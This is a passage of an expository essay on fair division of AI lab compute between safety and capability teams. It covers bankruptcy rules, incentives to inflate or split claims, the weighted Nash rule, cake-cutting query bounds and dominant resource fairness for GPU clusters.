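| Proportional | $c_iE/C$ | Every claimed hour counts the same |
| Uniform | $\min(c_i,\lambda)$ | Every team gets the same amount, unless it asks for less |
| Equal losses | $\max(0,\,c_i-\beta)$ | Every team goes without the same amount, unless it asked for less |
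| Talmud | $\min(c_i/2,\,\lambda)$ if $E\le C/2$; otherwise $\max(c_i/2,\,c_i-\beta)$ | Equal gains up to half of each claim, equal losses above that |

Here $\lambda$ is a common ceiling and $\beta$ a common loss, each set so that the awards add up to the pool.

For example, three capability teams might claim 60, 50 and 30 hours from a pool of 100, and two safety teams might claim 15 and 10. The claims total 165 hours, so the pool is 65 hours short.

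| Team and claim | Proportional | Uniform | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 60 | 36.4 | 25 | 46.25 | 41.25 |
| Capability, 50 | 30.3 | 25 | 36.25 | 31.25 |
| Capability, 30 | 18.2 | 25 | 16.25 | 15 |
| Safety, 15 | 9.1 | 15 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| Safety, 10 | 6.1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Both safety teams | 15.2 | 25 | 1.25 | 12.5 |

Under the proportional rule, each team gets about 61% of the hours it claimed. The uniform rule gives the safety teams everything they asked for, which leaves 75 hours for the three capability teams and sets the ceiling at 25 hours per team. Equal losses would take 13 hours from each team, but the smallest team asked for only 10, so it gets nothing and the other four lose 13.75 each. The Talmud rule gives every team at least half its claim, since the pool covers the 82.5 hours this takes. The remaining 17.5 hours go to the two largest claimants,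 which have lost the most, and leave each of them 18.75 hours short.

Safety's total can thus differ by a factor of twenty between rules, even with the same pool and the same claims. None of the rules depends on what the compute is for. The uniform rule favors the safety teams because their claims are small. If they asked for 60 and 50 hours while the capability teams asked for 30, 15 and 10, safety would get its largest total under equal losses.

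The Talmud rule is named after an ancient ruling about a man who died owing his three wives 100, 200 and 300. From an estate of 100 each wife gets a third, from an estate of 200 they get 50, 75 and 75, and from an estate of 300 they get 50, 100 and 150. The first division looks equal, the last looks proportional, and the middle one looks like neither. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler explained the pattern in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (1985) by using another Talmudic ruling, in which two people dispute a garment. Each concedes the part they do not claim, and they split the rest equally. Aumann and Maschler showed that under the Talmud rule, any two claimants divide their combined award in this way.

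The same check works for the five teams. The capability team claiming 30 and the safety team claiming 15 receive 22.5 hours between them. The safety team concedes the 7.5 hours it does not claim, the capability team concedes nothing, and they split the remaining 15 equally. This gives the capability team 15 hours and the safety team 7.5, as in the table.

### Due shares and envy

If each team claims exactly what it needs, a share of $x$ hours is worth $\min(x,c_i)$ to it and the whole pool is worth $\min(E,c_i)$. Proportionality among *n* teams then requires

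$$x_i\ \ge\ \frac{\min(E,c_i)}{n}.$$

For the five teams, the minimums are 12, 10, 6, 3 and 2 hours. The equal-losses rule gives both safety teams less than their minimums, while the other three rules give every team at least its minimum. Thomson calls this guarantee the "reasonable lower bound" and notes that the proportional rule can also fail it. If the largest capability team claimed 600 hours instead of 60, the proportional rule would give the safety teams 2.1 and 1.4 hours, which is below their minimums. A lab can prevent this by capping each claim at the size of the pool, *E*. The claims then total at most *nE*, so the proportional rule gives a team at least 1/*n* of an hour for each hour counted in its claim.

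If the lab gives no team more than it needs, the uniform division is the only envy-free one. A team with an unmet need envies any team that has more, so all teams with unmet needs must get the same amount, and no other team can get more. The remaining teams get their full needs, which are no larger than this common amount, and this is the division the uniform rule produces. Under the proportional rule, the safety team that needs 15 hours gets 9.1 and envies all three capability teams.

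The rules also differ in which teams lose hours if executives move 10 of the 100 hours to customers after the first division. The proportional rule takes a tenth of every team's award. The uniform rule takes all 10 hours from the capability teams, whose ceiling falls to 21.7 hours. The equal-losses rule takes 8.75 hours from the capability teams and 1.25 from safety, which leaves safety with none. Under all three rules, the new division is the same whether the lab recalculates from the original claims or treats the first awards as the new claims.

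With the Talmud rule, how the lab recalculates awards after a cut does make a difference. Recalculating from the original claims takes 5 hours from each of the two largest teams and nothing from the others. Treating the first awards as claims takes 2 hours from every team. A lab that uses this rule has to decide before the cut which method to use, because each favours different teams.

### What a larger claim brings

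Now let the safety team that needs 15 hours claim 30, while the others stay honest:

| Rule | Award if it claims 15 | Award if it claims 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Uniform | 15 | 22.5 |
| Equal losses | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Talmud | 7.5 | 15 |

The team's award rises under every rule. If the team has no use for more than 15 hours, it benefits under every rule except the uniform rule, which already gave it all it needed. Under the Talmud rule, doubling its claim gets it exactly 15 hours. Under the proportional rule, it gets 1.7 hours more than it needs, and a claim of about 26.5 hours would have been enough.

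A team that can always use more compute, however, gains more from a small exaggeration under the uniform rule. There, each extra hour it claims brings it a full hour, up to a ceiling of 22.5 hours in this case. Under the proportional rule, the first extra hour it claims brings only about 0.55 of an hour.

If every team exaggerates, the choice of rule may hardly matter. Suppose the lab uses the proportional rule and accepts no claim above 100 hours. The three capability teams each claim 100. The two safety teams can then get the 15 and 10 hours they need by claiming 60 and 40, because claims total 400 hours, the budget is 100, and each team receives a quarter of its claim. The awards are 25, 25, 25, 15 and 10, the same as the uniform rule gives when every team is honest. No team can do better by changing its claim, because the capability teams are already claiming the maximum and the safety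 teams have what they need.

If all five teams always want more, each claims 100 hours and gets 20 under any of the four rules. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) cites a general version of this result, proved by Ashlagi and colleagues in 2012. When all claimants face the same limit on their claims, any rule that hands out the whole pool, treats equal claims equally and never gives a smaller claimant more than a larger one leads to equal shares (or to the limit itself, if that is smaller). Safety would then get 40 hours in total, only because two of the five teams are safety teams.

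People also ask for too much when they aren't trying to game a rule. *Autopilot* (2020), by Krzysztof Rzadca and colleagues, describes this in Google's shared computing clusters. Users there set a limit on the processor time and memory their job may use, and they leave a margin because a job that exceeds its limit may slow down or fail. The gap between limit and actual use was 46 percent for jobs with limits set by hand and 23 percent for those with limits set by software. These limits applied to running jobs, not to quarterly budgets for AI chips, but a team that could run out of hours halfway through an experiment has the same reason to leave a margin.

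This kind of caution does more harm under the uniform rule than under the proportional one. If all five teams double their claims, the proportional awards don't change, because each team's share of the total claims stays the same. But the uniform rule gives each team 20 hours, so the two safety teams together get 15 hours more than they need, while all three capability teams get less than they need.

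### The theorems on the uniform rule

The main reason to choose the uniform rule is a theorem in Sprumont's *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (1991). Single-peaked means that each party has one best amount and likes a share less the further it is from that amount in either direction. If preferences are single-peaked, the uniform rule is the only one that is efficient, truthful and anonymous (shares do not depend on the parties' names). When the best amounts add up to more than the pool, efficiency means that nobody gets more than their best amount.

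The uniform rule is truthful because no team can gain by misreporting how much compute it wants. A team below the ceiling already gets the amount it wants, while a team at the ceiling would like more but can't raise the ceiling by claiming more. Claiming less either changes nothing or reduces its share.

Proving that no other rule is truthful, efficient and anonymous is harder. Sprumont first proves that a truthful and efficient rule must set a range of amounts for each party that does not depend on that party's report, and give the party the amount in that range closest to the one it most prefers. Anonymity requires the rule to set everyone's range by the same method. When the pool is too small, efficiency sets the bottom of the range at zero, and the requirement that the awards add up to the pool determines the top.

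All three conditions are necessary. Equal division regardless of claims is truthful and anonymous, but it gives hours to teams that cannot use them. The proportional rule is efficient and anonymous but rewards exaggeration. A queue, in which each team takes what it wants until the pool runs out, is efficient and truthful, but the allocation depends on the order of the teams. If the capability teams claiming 60 and 50 hours went first, they would take the whole pool.

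*An alternative characterization of the uniform rule* (Ching, 1994) strengthened the theorem by replacing anonymity with the weaker condition that parties with the same preferences get equal treatment. Sprumont also shows that envy-freeness can replace anonymity. The uniform rule is therefore the only rule that gives a lab efficiency, truthfulness and no envy, as long as all its compute is identical and its teams' preferences are single-peaked.

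Compute fits the assumption imperfectly. Too many shifts make a worker worse off, but a team with more hours than it needs can leave the chips idle. The uniform rule is still truthful in the sense that a team gains nothing by exaggerating. But a team that needs 15 hours is now indifferent between claiming 15 and 30, and if it is at all unsure of its needs, it will lean towards 30. Penalising a team for unused hours, perhaps by reducing its next budget, would give it a reason to claim only 15.

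The theorems also treat all teams as equals. Barberà, Jackson and Neme's *Strategy-Proof Allotment Rules* (1997) covers parties that have different priorities or start with claims to some minimum or maximum amount. Allowing unequal treatment admits many more truthful and efficient rules, which the paper characterises. A simple one is the weighted uniform rule, which gives team $i$ the smaller of $c_i$ and $w_i\lambda$, so that each team's ceiling is proportional to its entitlement. Yamamoto's *A Certain Notion of Strategy Freedom under Retail Competition in Claims Problems* (2024) derives the same rule for supply chains, where shops inflate their orders when a manufacturer cannot fill them all. It is the only rule in that setting that satisfies both some standard requirements and a condition meant to discourage inflated orders.

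### Making false claims expensive

Courts deal with inflated claims by demanding evidence and punishing fraud. A lab could similarly ask teams to justify their requests and deduct hours from those that overstated them. Honest teams would bear a burden too, because somebody has to write the justification. Zumer and colleagues find that when claimants always want more, a rule induces honesty only if the burden of justifying a true hour never exceeds the smallest gain an extra claimed hour can bring, and the penalty for claiming a false hour is never less than the largest such gain.

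By this test, the proportional and uniform rules do equally badly. Under either rule, a team that claims one more hour can gain almost nothing or almost a full hour, depending on the other claims. A team would therefore have to lose nothing by proving an honest claim, and lose at least an hour for every hour it claims falsely. The same applies to the equal-losses rule when there are three or more claimants.

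A variant of the Talmud rule induces honesty over the widest range of burdens from proving true claims and making false ones. It switches from equal gains to equal losses at 1/*n* of each claim instead of at half. With five teams, it induces honesty whenever the burden is at most 0.2 of an hour for proving a true hour and at least 0.8 for claiming a false one. In the running example, before subtracting any burdens, it gives the capability teams 45, 35 and 15 hours and the safety teams 3 and 2. Every team gets its proportional minimum, but the safety teams' total of 5 hours is a fifth of what they get under the uniform rule.

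### Splitting and merging teams

A team can also change how many claimants it counts as. Suppose the capability team claiming 60 hours becomes two teams that claim 30 each, with the same people and the same experiments:

| Rule | One team claiming 60 | Two teams claiming 30 each, together |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Uniform | 25 | 37.5 |
| Equal losses | 46.25 | 38 |
| Talmud | 41.25 | 33.75 |

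Under the uniform rule, the team that splits gets 50% more compute at the expense of the other two capability teams, which fall from 25 hours to 18.75 each. The safety teams lose nothing because their claims are still below the ceiling. Under the equal-losses rule, teams lose by splitting and gain by merging. If the two safety teams merged and claimed 25 hours together, their total would rise from 1.25 hours to 8.75. Under the Talmud rule, teams never gain by splitting when the pool covers more than half of the total claimed, as it does here, and never gain by merging when it covers less than half.

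Only the proportional rule gives a group the same total whether its claims are split or merged, as the example shows. If every claim is split into 5-hour units, each belonging to a separate team, there are 33 identical claims, and equal treatment gives each one 100/33, or about 3.03 hours. If splitting and merging never change a group's total, the team that claimed 60 hours must get the sum for its 12 units, about 36.4 hours. The same calculation gives every other team its proportional award.

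This argument works whenever the claims are whole multiples of some common unit. Calleja et al. (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, prove that when claims are positive rational numbers, the proportional rule is the only rule that resists merging and splitting by identical claimants. One mild further condition extends the result to all claims. O'Neill had already shown that the proportional rule is the only one that resists merging and splitting by any claimants and also meets several other conditions. De Frutos's *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (1999) treats merging and splitting separately and characterises the rules that resist each.

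Teams can get the same effect without reorganising if one of them puts part of its work into another's request. In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) give an example with claims of 1, 3 and 3 on a pool of 6. The uniform rule awards 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second claimant passes one unit of its claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3 and everyone gets 2, so the pair's total rises from 3.5 to 4. Ju and colleagues prove that with three or more claimants, the proportional rule is the only one that prevents this gain, divides the whole pool, gives nothing to those who claim nothing and never makes an award negative. This holds even if the rule only has to prevent gains from transfers between two claimants, which are the easiest to arrange.

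A lab cannot have complete protection against both inflated and divided claims if it also wants efficiency and equal treatment. Complete protection against inflated claims requires the uniform rule, but complete protection against divided claims requires the proportional rule, which gives different awards. Inflated claims are probably the greater danger. Executives can see when a team has split in two and can still count it as one, but they often cannot tell whether it needs 15 hours or 30. The uniform rule has less of an advantage where teams work closely together, because they can shift hours between their requests, which is harder to spot than a reorganisation.

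### A fixed share for each side

A lab can limit the damage from splitting by first fixing a share for each side. Suppose it assigns 20 percent of the pool to safety and 80 percent to capability, then applies the uniform rule within each side. The safety teams, which claim 15 and 10 hours, get 10 hours each. The capability teams get 26.7 hours each.

*Streaming problems as (multi-issue) claims problems* (2024) describes other two-stage rules, which also use claims at the first stage. If the lab treated safety as claiming 25 hours and capability as claiming 140, the proportional rule would give safety 15.2 hours and the uniform rule would give it 25. Each side could then gain if all its teams exaggerated together. Fixed shares remove that incentive because the teams' claims don't affect how many hours each side gets.

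In this example, the entitlement gives the safety teams 20 hours, 5 fewer than the plain uniform rule would. But it protects their total when the number of teams changes. If each capability team split into ten equal teams, the plain uniform rule would cut safety's total from 25 hours to 6.4, while the fixed share would keep it at 20. A lab could get both advantages by making the 20 percent a minimum, so that safety gets either 20 hours or its total under the plain uniform rule, whichever is larger.

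Fixing each side's share does not stop a team from gaining hours within its side by splitting. If the team claiming 60 hours becomes two, its total rises from 26.7 to 40 of the capability side's 80 hours, and the other two capability teams get 20 each. Fixing the shares also does not prevent ordinary envy between sides. The safety team that needs 15 hours gets 10 and would rather have a capability team's 26.7. That safety team has no weighted envy, however, if the lab divides each side's entitlement equally among its teams, which gives each safety team a weight of 10 percent and each capability team 26.7 percent.

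The lab also has to decide what happens to hours that one side cannot use. Suppose the safety teams need only 6 hours each in some quarter. A strict 20 percent share for safety leaves 8 hours idle. The weighted uniform rule, with the same weights, gives those hours to the capability teams, raising each to 29.3 hours. The safety teams lose nothing that quarter. But if executives later treat the low claims as evidence that safety needs a smaller entitlement, the safety teams will have good reason to claim the full 20 hours and waste some of them.

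## Dividing a pool of unlike chips and time slots

When all compute is identical, one team can gain an hour only if another loses one. Real pools contain new and old chips, and time slots before and after a deadline, and teams value these differently. Every team can then get a share that it values at more than its entitlement, because each can give up what matters less to it than to the others.

### Trading new chips for old ones

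Suppose the pool holds 50 new chips and 50 old ones, which teams can share by the hour. The capability team values a new chip at 3 points and an old one at 1, because its training runs benefit from faster hardware. The safety team values either kind at 1, because its experiments again work equally well on both. The whole pool is worth 200 points to the capability team and 100 to the safety team. With entitlements of 80 and 20 percent, the capability team is due 160 points and the safety team 20.

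The pro rata split gives the safety team 10 chips of each type and the capability team 40 of each, which is exactly what each is due. With additive valuations, a pro rata split always gives each team its due, just as halving each chip type did when entitlements were equal.

Both teams can gain from there by trading. The safety team loses nothing if it swaps a new chip for one old chip, and the capability team would pay up to three old chips for a new one. If the safety team trades away all 10 of its new chips, the result depends on the rate:

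| Old chips paid for each new one | Safety's share | Worth to safety | Capability's share | Worth to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade (pro rata) | 10 new, 10 old | 20 | 40 new, 40 old | 160 |
| 1 | 20 old | 20 | 50 new, 30 old | 180 |
| 2 | 30 old | 30 | 50 new, 20 old | 170 |
| 3 | 40 old | 40 | 50 new, 10 old | 160 |

All three trades lead to divisions that are Pareto efficient and free of weighted envy. To check this, let the safety team have $s$ old chips and the capability team everything else. The two conditions are

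$$\frac{s}{0.2}\ge\frac{100-s}{0.8}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{200-s}{0.8}\ge\frac{s}{0.2}.$$

The first gives $s\ge 20$ and the second gives $s\le 40$. Weighted proportionality gives the same range. With two teams, the two guarantees are equivalent even when entitlements are unequal, because $v_i(A_i)/w_i\ge (v_i(M)-v_i(A_i))/w_j$ rearranges to $v_i(A_i)\ge w_i\,v_i(M)$ when the weights sum to 1.

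A safety team that gets only old chips may therefore have no grievance, but this depends on its work. If its experiments also ran three times as fast on new chips, the pool would be worth 200 points to it and its fair share would be 40 points. Twenty old chips would give it only half of that, even though they are a fifth of the chips. The researcher who complained that OpenAI's superalignment team had most of its compute on the oldest cluster was pointing to a difference that a percentage of chips doesn't measure.

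### The weighted Nash rule

Neither guarantee tells the lab where to stop between 20 and 40 old chips. The weighted Nash rule does. It chooses the division that maximises the product of the teams' values, each raised to the power of its entitlement:

$$\prod_i v_i(A_i)^{w_i}.$$

The rule is named after John Nash, whose 1950 solution to the bargaining problem maximises a product of gains. Like the two guarantees, it requires no exchange rate between safety and capability, since doubling a team's points multiplies every division's product by the same factor and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

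In the example the rule maximises $s^{0.2}(200-s)^{0.8}$. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.2}{s}=\frac{0.8}{200-s},\quad\text{so}\quad s=40.$$

The safety team gets 40 old chips, twice what it is due, and the capability team gets the other 60 chips, worth the 160 points it is due. Giving the safety team new chips as well would lower the product, because the capability team would lose 3 points for each one.

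A market with unequal budgets explains why the whole gain goes to one side. Suppose the lab gives the safety team 20 tokens and the capability team 80. The teams buy every chip when the price is 1.5 tokens for a new chip and 0.5 for an old one. The safety team spends its 20 tokens on 40 old chips, while the capability team buys all 50 new chips for 75 tokens and 10 old ones for 5. Because the capability team buys both types, the price ratio has to match its valuation of 3 to 1, and at that ratio it gains nothing by trading. The safety team gains because it values the two types equally and can buy old chips at a third of the price of new ones.

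With entitlements of 60 and 40 percent, the prices would be 1.2 and 0.8, and each team would buy only the type that suits it. Capability would get 150 points instead of 120, and safety 50 instead of 40, so both would get 25 percent more than their due. The rule therefore does not inherently favor the smaller team, but if one team is so small that the other buys both types, the small team gets the whole gain.

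### Why the rule is fair to any number of teams

Economists call this arrangement a Fisher market, and its prices give a short proof of both weighted guarantees. Assume that valuations are additive, that teams can share each type in any proportion, and that every team has a positive weight and values something in the pool. Let $A$ be the division that the rule selects, and let $v_{ig}$ be team $i$'s value for one unit of type $g$. Define the price of type $g$ as

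$$p_g=\max_i \frac{w_i\,v_{ig}}{v_i(A_i)}.$$

The fraction is the rate at which the logarithm of the product rises when team $i$ gets more of type $g$. Any team that holds some of type $g$ must have the largest fraction, since otherwise moving a little of it to a team with a larger one would increase the product. Adding up the prices of everything team $j$ holds therefore gives

$$p(A_j)=\frac{w_j\,v_j(A_j)}{v_j(A_j)}=w_j.$$

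Each team's share costs exactly its weight, and the whole pool costs 1. By the definition of the price, no bundle $B$ can offer team $i$ more value per token than its own share does:

$$v_i(B)\le \frac{p(B)}{w_i}\,v_i(A_i).$$

If $B$ is another team's share $A_j$, which costs $w_j$, this becomes $v_i(A_j)/w_j\le v_i(A_i)/w_i$, which is weighted envy-freeness. If $B$ is the whole pool, it becomes $v_i(A_i)\ge w_i\,v_i(M)$, which is weighted proportionality. The division is also Pareto efficient, because making one team better off without making another worse off would raise the product.

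The proof also covers time slots, because the same kind of chip in two different weeks counts as two types. A lab dividing four kinds of chip over a 13-week quarter therefore has 52 types. The proof assumes that teams report their values honestly, but a team can sometimes gain by misstating them.

### Cutting a calendar

A team's valuation of machine time can be hard to put into a table because it may change by the hour as a deadline approaches or a data set arrives. Mathematicians model such a pool as a cake, a line that can be cut at any point and whose parts each party values in its own way. A mediator can learn the valuations only by asking a team what a given stretch is worth to it, or where a stretch has to end to be worth a given amount.

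*The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* (Cseh and Fleiner, 2017) describes Cut Near-Halves, a two-party procedure that Jack Robertson and William Webb published in 1998. In this example, the safety team's demand is 1, the capability team's is 4, and each team values the whole calendar at 5.

1. The safety team has the smaller demand, so it cuts. It divides the calendar into parts that it values at 2 and 3. The capability team takes a part that it values at least as highly as the safety team does. There must be one, because both teams' values add up to 5.
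2. If the capability team took the part worth 3, each team is still due 1, and they split the remainder by cut-and-choose. If it took the part worth 2, it is still due 2 and the safety team 1. They rescale so that both value the remainder at 3, the safety team cuts it into parts worth 1 and 2, and the capability team again takes a part that it values at least as highly.
3. If that part was the one worth 2, the safety team keeps the other and they are done. If it was the one worth 1, cut-and-choose settles the rest.

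This takes at most three rounds of two questions each. The capability team always gets at least 4 by its own valuation. For example, suppose its first part was the one the safety team values at 2 and the capability team values at $v\ge 2$. The later rounds guarantee the capability team two-thirds of the remainder, so its total is at least $v+\tfrac23(5-v)=\tfrac{10}{3}+\tfrac{v}{3}\ge 4$.

The same procedure works on the two-chip pool if the lab lines up the new chips first and the old ones after them. The safety team cuts after the 40th chip, and the capability team takes those 40 chips, all new. The safety team then cuts after the next 20 chips, 10 new and 10 old, and the capability team takes those too. The teams split the remaining 40 old chips equally, which leaves the safety team with 20 old chips and the capability team with a share worth 180 points. This result is at the opposite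 end of the fair range from the weighted Nash rule, because the safety team cuts in every round and, as in cut-and-choose, the chooser gets the surplus.

### How many questions and handovers

For two parties, Cut Near-Halves takes at most $2\lceil\log_2 D\rceil$ questions, where $D$ is the sum of the demands in whole numbers. Cseh and Fleiner extend the idea to *n* parties. Everyone marks the point that splits the cake into near-halves, and the mediator reads the marks from left to right, adding up the parties' demands until they reach half. The party at that point makes the cut. Those with earlier marks share the left part and those with later marks the right, while the cutter may have a claim on both. The procedure then repeats within each part. It never takes more than

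$$2(n-1)\lceil\log_2 D\rceil$$

questions, and Cseh and Fleiner prove that no procedure can do better by more than a constant factor. Ten teams with entitlements in whole percentages would answer at most 126 questions. The older method of replacing each team with several equal clones could take about 700.

The bound is higher when expressing the entitlements as a ratio takes larger whole numbers. An entitlement of 20 percent means demands of 1 and 4 and at most 6 questions, while 19 percent means demands of 19 and 81 and as many as 14 questions. *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* (Brandl and Mackenzie, 2025) proves that if any entitlement is an irrational number, no procedure is guaranteed to finish within a fixed number of questions, even for two parties. Some procedures do always finish eventually. A lab can avoid the problem by rounding entitlements to the nearest hundredth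 of a percent, which limits the number of questions for two teams to 28.

Shimon Even and Azaria Paz conjectured in 1984 that, with equal entitlements, no deterministic procedure could guarantee proportionality with a number of cutting questions that grows only in proportion to *n*. Arndt, Im and colleagues (2026) set out to prove the conjecture but refuted it instead, in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*. Their procedure uses fewer cutting questions but may use on the order of $n^2$ valuation questions, so it doesn't contradict the known minimum of about $n\log n$ for both kinds together.

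For a computing cluster, the number of cuts in the final schedule probably matters more than the number of questions, because at each cut one team has to save its work and another has to load its own. With equal entitlements, $n-1$ cuts are enough, and each team gets a single block of time. Unequal entitlements can require more. Suppose a capability team due 55 percent values the first and last weeks of a three-week calendar equally and the middle week not at all, while a safety team due 45 percent values only the middle week. To get its share, the capability team needs time in both outer weeks and the safety team needs time in the middle one, so the schedule has at least two cuts.

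*Cake-Cutting with Different Entitlements* (Segal-Halevi, 2018) generalises this example to show that *n* parties may require $2n-2$ cuts. *Disproportionate division* (Crew, Narayanan and Sprikl, 2019) proves that $3n-4$ always suffice. For ten teams, the worst case is therefore between 18 and 26 cuts, compared with 9 under equal entitlements.

Stating entitlements in hours prevents a lab from adjusting the scale of value to suit itself, but the division must then meet a condition on hours as well as on value. *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting* (Kawase, Roy and Sanpui, 2026) studies divisions that give each of *n* parties exactly 1/*n* of the length and at least 1/*n* of the value. Such a division always exists with $2n-2$ cuts, but no deterministic procedure using the two standard kinds of question is guaranteed to find one in finitely many steps, even for two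 parties with identical valuations. If the lab accepts a small shortfall in value, a finite procedure can make the lengths exactly equal.

### Envy-freeness for three or more teams

With three or more teams, a proportional division can leave envy, and removing it took decades of work. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor found the first procedure for any number of parties in 1995, but it had no limit on the number of questions that depended only on *n*. Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie supplied one in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents* (2016). Their limit is

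$$n^{n^{n^{n^{n^{n}}}}}.$$

For two parties this formula gives $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ questions, though cut-and-choose takes two. The best known lower bound, which Ariel Procaccia proved in 2009, grows only as $n^2$.

The procedure allocates the cake in stages. One team cuts what is left into *n* pieces that it values equally, and the mediator trims some of them so that each team can take one without envy. The trimmings go back into the remainder. After enough rounds, one team may prefer its own share to another's by more than it values the entire remainder. The first team then "dominates" the second, meaning it would not envy the second even if the second got the whole remainder. Once every team outside some group dominates every team inside it, the outsiders can leave and the group divides the remainder in the same way. The bound is enormous because the 2016 version may have to produce a huge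 number of partial allocations before this happens.

Between September and November 2026, researchers working with AI systems brought the bound down to a polynomial. *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) lowered it to $n^{O(1)}2^n$. ChatGPT suggested replacing the part of the old procedure that used the most questions and developed a complete but slower protocol, which Ye and Bai then improved by discarding troublesome partial allocations early. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) used random choices to bring the average to roughly $n^{30}$ questions, and *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) lowered the average to the order of $n^{12}\log n$.

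*A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) then removed the need for randomness. Its main theorem, with a proof in the proof checker Lean, limits the number of questions to order $n^7\log n$, and a variant lowers this to $n^6\log n$. The main saving is in the trimming step, where earlier procedures searched through possible orders of parties and pieces. Aziz's procedure considers all $n!$ ways of matching parties to pieces at once, asks one shared set of questions, and uses the median of the resulting estimates to rule out at least half of the remaining matchings each time.

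*Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026) gives a procedure that is slower than Ye and Bai's but has a proof of only a few pages. Claude and ChatGPT drafted all the proofs, and Psomas rejected several faster protocols as too complicated. Psomas considers the Aziz–Mackenzie solution poorly understood even by specialists, and notes that an earlier version of it contained an error. A lab also has reason to prefer the simpler procedure, because teams are unlikely to trust a division that nobody can explain to them.

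These results assume equal entitlements, but cloning extends them to unequal ones. If three teams are entitled to shares in the ratio 1:2:2, the mediator can divide the cake among five clones without envy and give each team its clones' pieces. Each clone values its own piece at least as highly as any piece held by another team's clone. The division is therefore weighted envy-free, meaning that each team's average value per clone is at least as high for its own share as for any other team's. The work required then depends on the number of clones rather than teams, and an entitlement of 6 percent would require at least 50 clones even if there were only a handful of teams.

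Even with Aziz's bound, $n^6\log_2 n$ is about 3.3 million for ten teams, which is too many questions to ask people. A program that holds each team's valuation could answer them, but a lab that had such a program could usually break the calendar into blocks and compute the weighted Nash division directly. Walter Stromquist proved in 2008 that if each team must get a single unbroken block, no finite procedure can guarantee exact envy-freeness for three or more teams.

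### Chips, memory and network in fixed ratios

New and old chips can replace one another, but chips, memory and network capacity usually can't, because a job that runs out of memory can't use another chip. Valuations are then no longer additive, since memory is worth nothing without chips. In *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues designed a rule for teams whose tasks use resources in fixed ratios.

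A team's dominant resource is the one of which its tasks take up the largest fraction of the pool, and its dominant share is the fraction of that resource it receives. The rule raises all teams' dominant shares together until a resource runs out. In the standard example, the pool has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. User A's tasks each take 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. User B's tasks each take 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so B's dominant resource is processors. If A runs $x$ tasks and B runs $y$, equal dominant shares mean

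$$\frac{2x}{9}=\frac{y}{3}.$$

The processors run out at $x=3$ and $y=2$, when both dominant shares are two-thirds. If each user had received half of every resource, the first could have run only 2.25 tasks and the second only 1.5.

*An Efficient and Fair Multi-Resource Allocation Mechanism for Heterogeneous Servers* (2017) sets out the weighted form, which divides each team's dominant share by its weight before equalising the results. If A is a safety team entitled to 20 percent and B a capability team entitled to 80, the safety team runs 1 task and the capability team 2.67. Their dominant shares are 22.2 and 88.9 percent, both above their entitlements. The pro rata split would have supported 0.9 and 2.4 tasks.

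The same holds whenever every team uses some of every resource. When the first resource runs out, team $i$ has a dominant share of $w_i t$, where $t$ is a level common to all teams. No team uses a larger fraction of the exhausted resource than of its dominant one, so together they use at most $\sum_i w_i t=t$ of it. They use all of it, so $t\ge 1$, and every team has a dominant share of at least $w_i$, the most it could use under the pro rata split. Computer scientists call this guarantee the sharing incentive, because no team would do better by taking its fraction of the machines and leaving.

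Weighted envy-freeness follows from the same quantities. *Per-Server Dominant-Share Fairness (PS-DSF)* (2016) uses a definition in which team $i$ compares its share with team $j$'s share scaled by $w_i/w_j$. Team $j$ holds at most $w_j t$ of any resource, so its scaled share contains at most $w_i t$ of team $i$'s dominant resource, which is the amount team $i$ already has.

The rule is also truthful. Suppose a team misstates its ratio and the common level ends up at $t'$. If $t'\le t$, the team gets at most $w_i t'$ of every resource, so it has no more of its true dominant resource than it would have had by reporting honestly. If $t'>t$, every other team gets more of everything, including the resource that runs out under honest reporting, which leaves less of that resource for the team that lied. In both cases, the team cannot run more tasks by lying.

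*No justified complaints* (2011) questions whether to count a team's dominant resource, and proposes looking at the bottlenecks of the whole system instead. In the weighted example, only processors run out. Dividing them by entitlement would give the safety team 1.8 processors, enough for 1.8 tasks because memory is plentiful, and would cut the capability team to 2.4 tasks. The objection to dominant resource fairness is that it counts the safety team's heavy memory use against it, even though nobody else wants that memory. This is fair if memory is always in surplus, but dividing by bottleneck gives the capability team no more than the pro rata split does.

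Some pools have both problems because they contain memory that every team needs and several kinds of chip that only some teams can use. *Dominant Resource Fairness with Meta-Types* (2020) extends the rule to such cases and proves that the extension is efficient, weighted envy-free and truthful.

### Schedulers for GPU clusters

*THEMIS* (Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues, 2019) uses records from a large company's cluster to show that training jobs break two assumptions behind dominant resource fairness. The rule gives each resource that comes free to the user with the smallest share, which works if tasks finish quickly. In these records the median training task lasted about 3.75 hours, so a new arrival could wait a long time. The rule also assumes that it doesn't matter where the GPUs are, but some models run much more slowly when their GPUs are in different machines, while others hardly slow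 down.

In one of their examples, two placement-sensitive jobs share two machines with four GPUs each. Dominant resource fairness lets each job have four GPUs spread across both machines, although each would run faster with a machine to itself. In another, a job whose speed doesn't depend on placement has a four-GPU machine, while a placement-sensitive job has two machines with two GPUs each. The sensitive job's owner envies the other owner, so the allocation isn't envy-free. It isn't efficient either, because a swap would speed up the sensitive job without slowing the other. One cluster operator told the researchers that frustrated groups "attempt or succeed at buying their own hardware".

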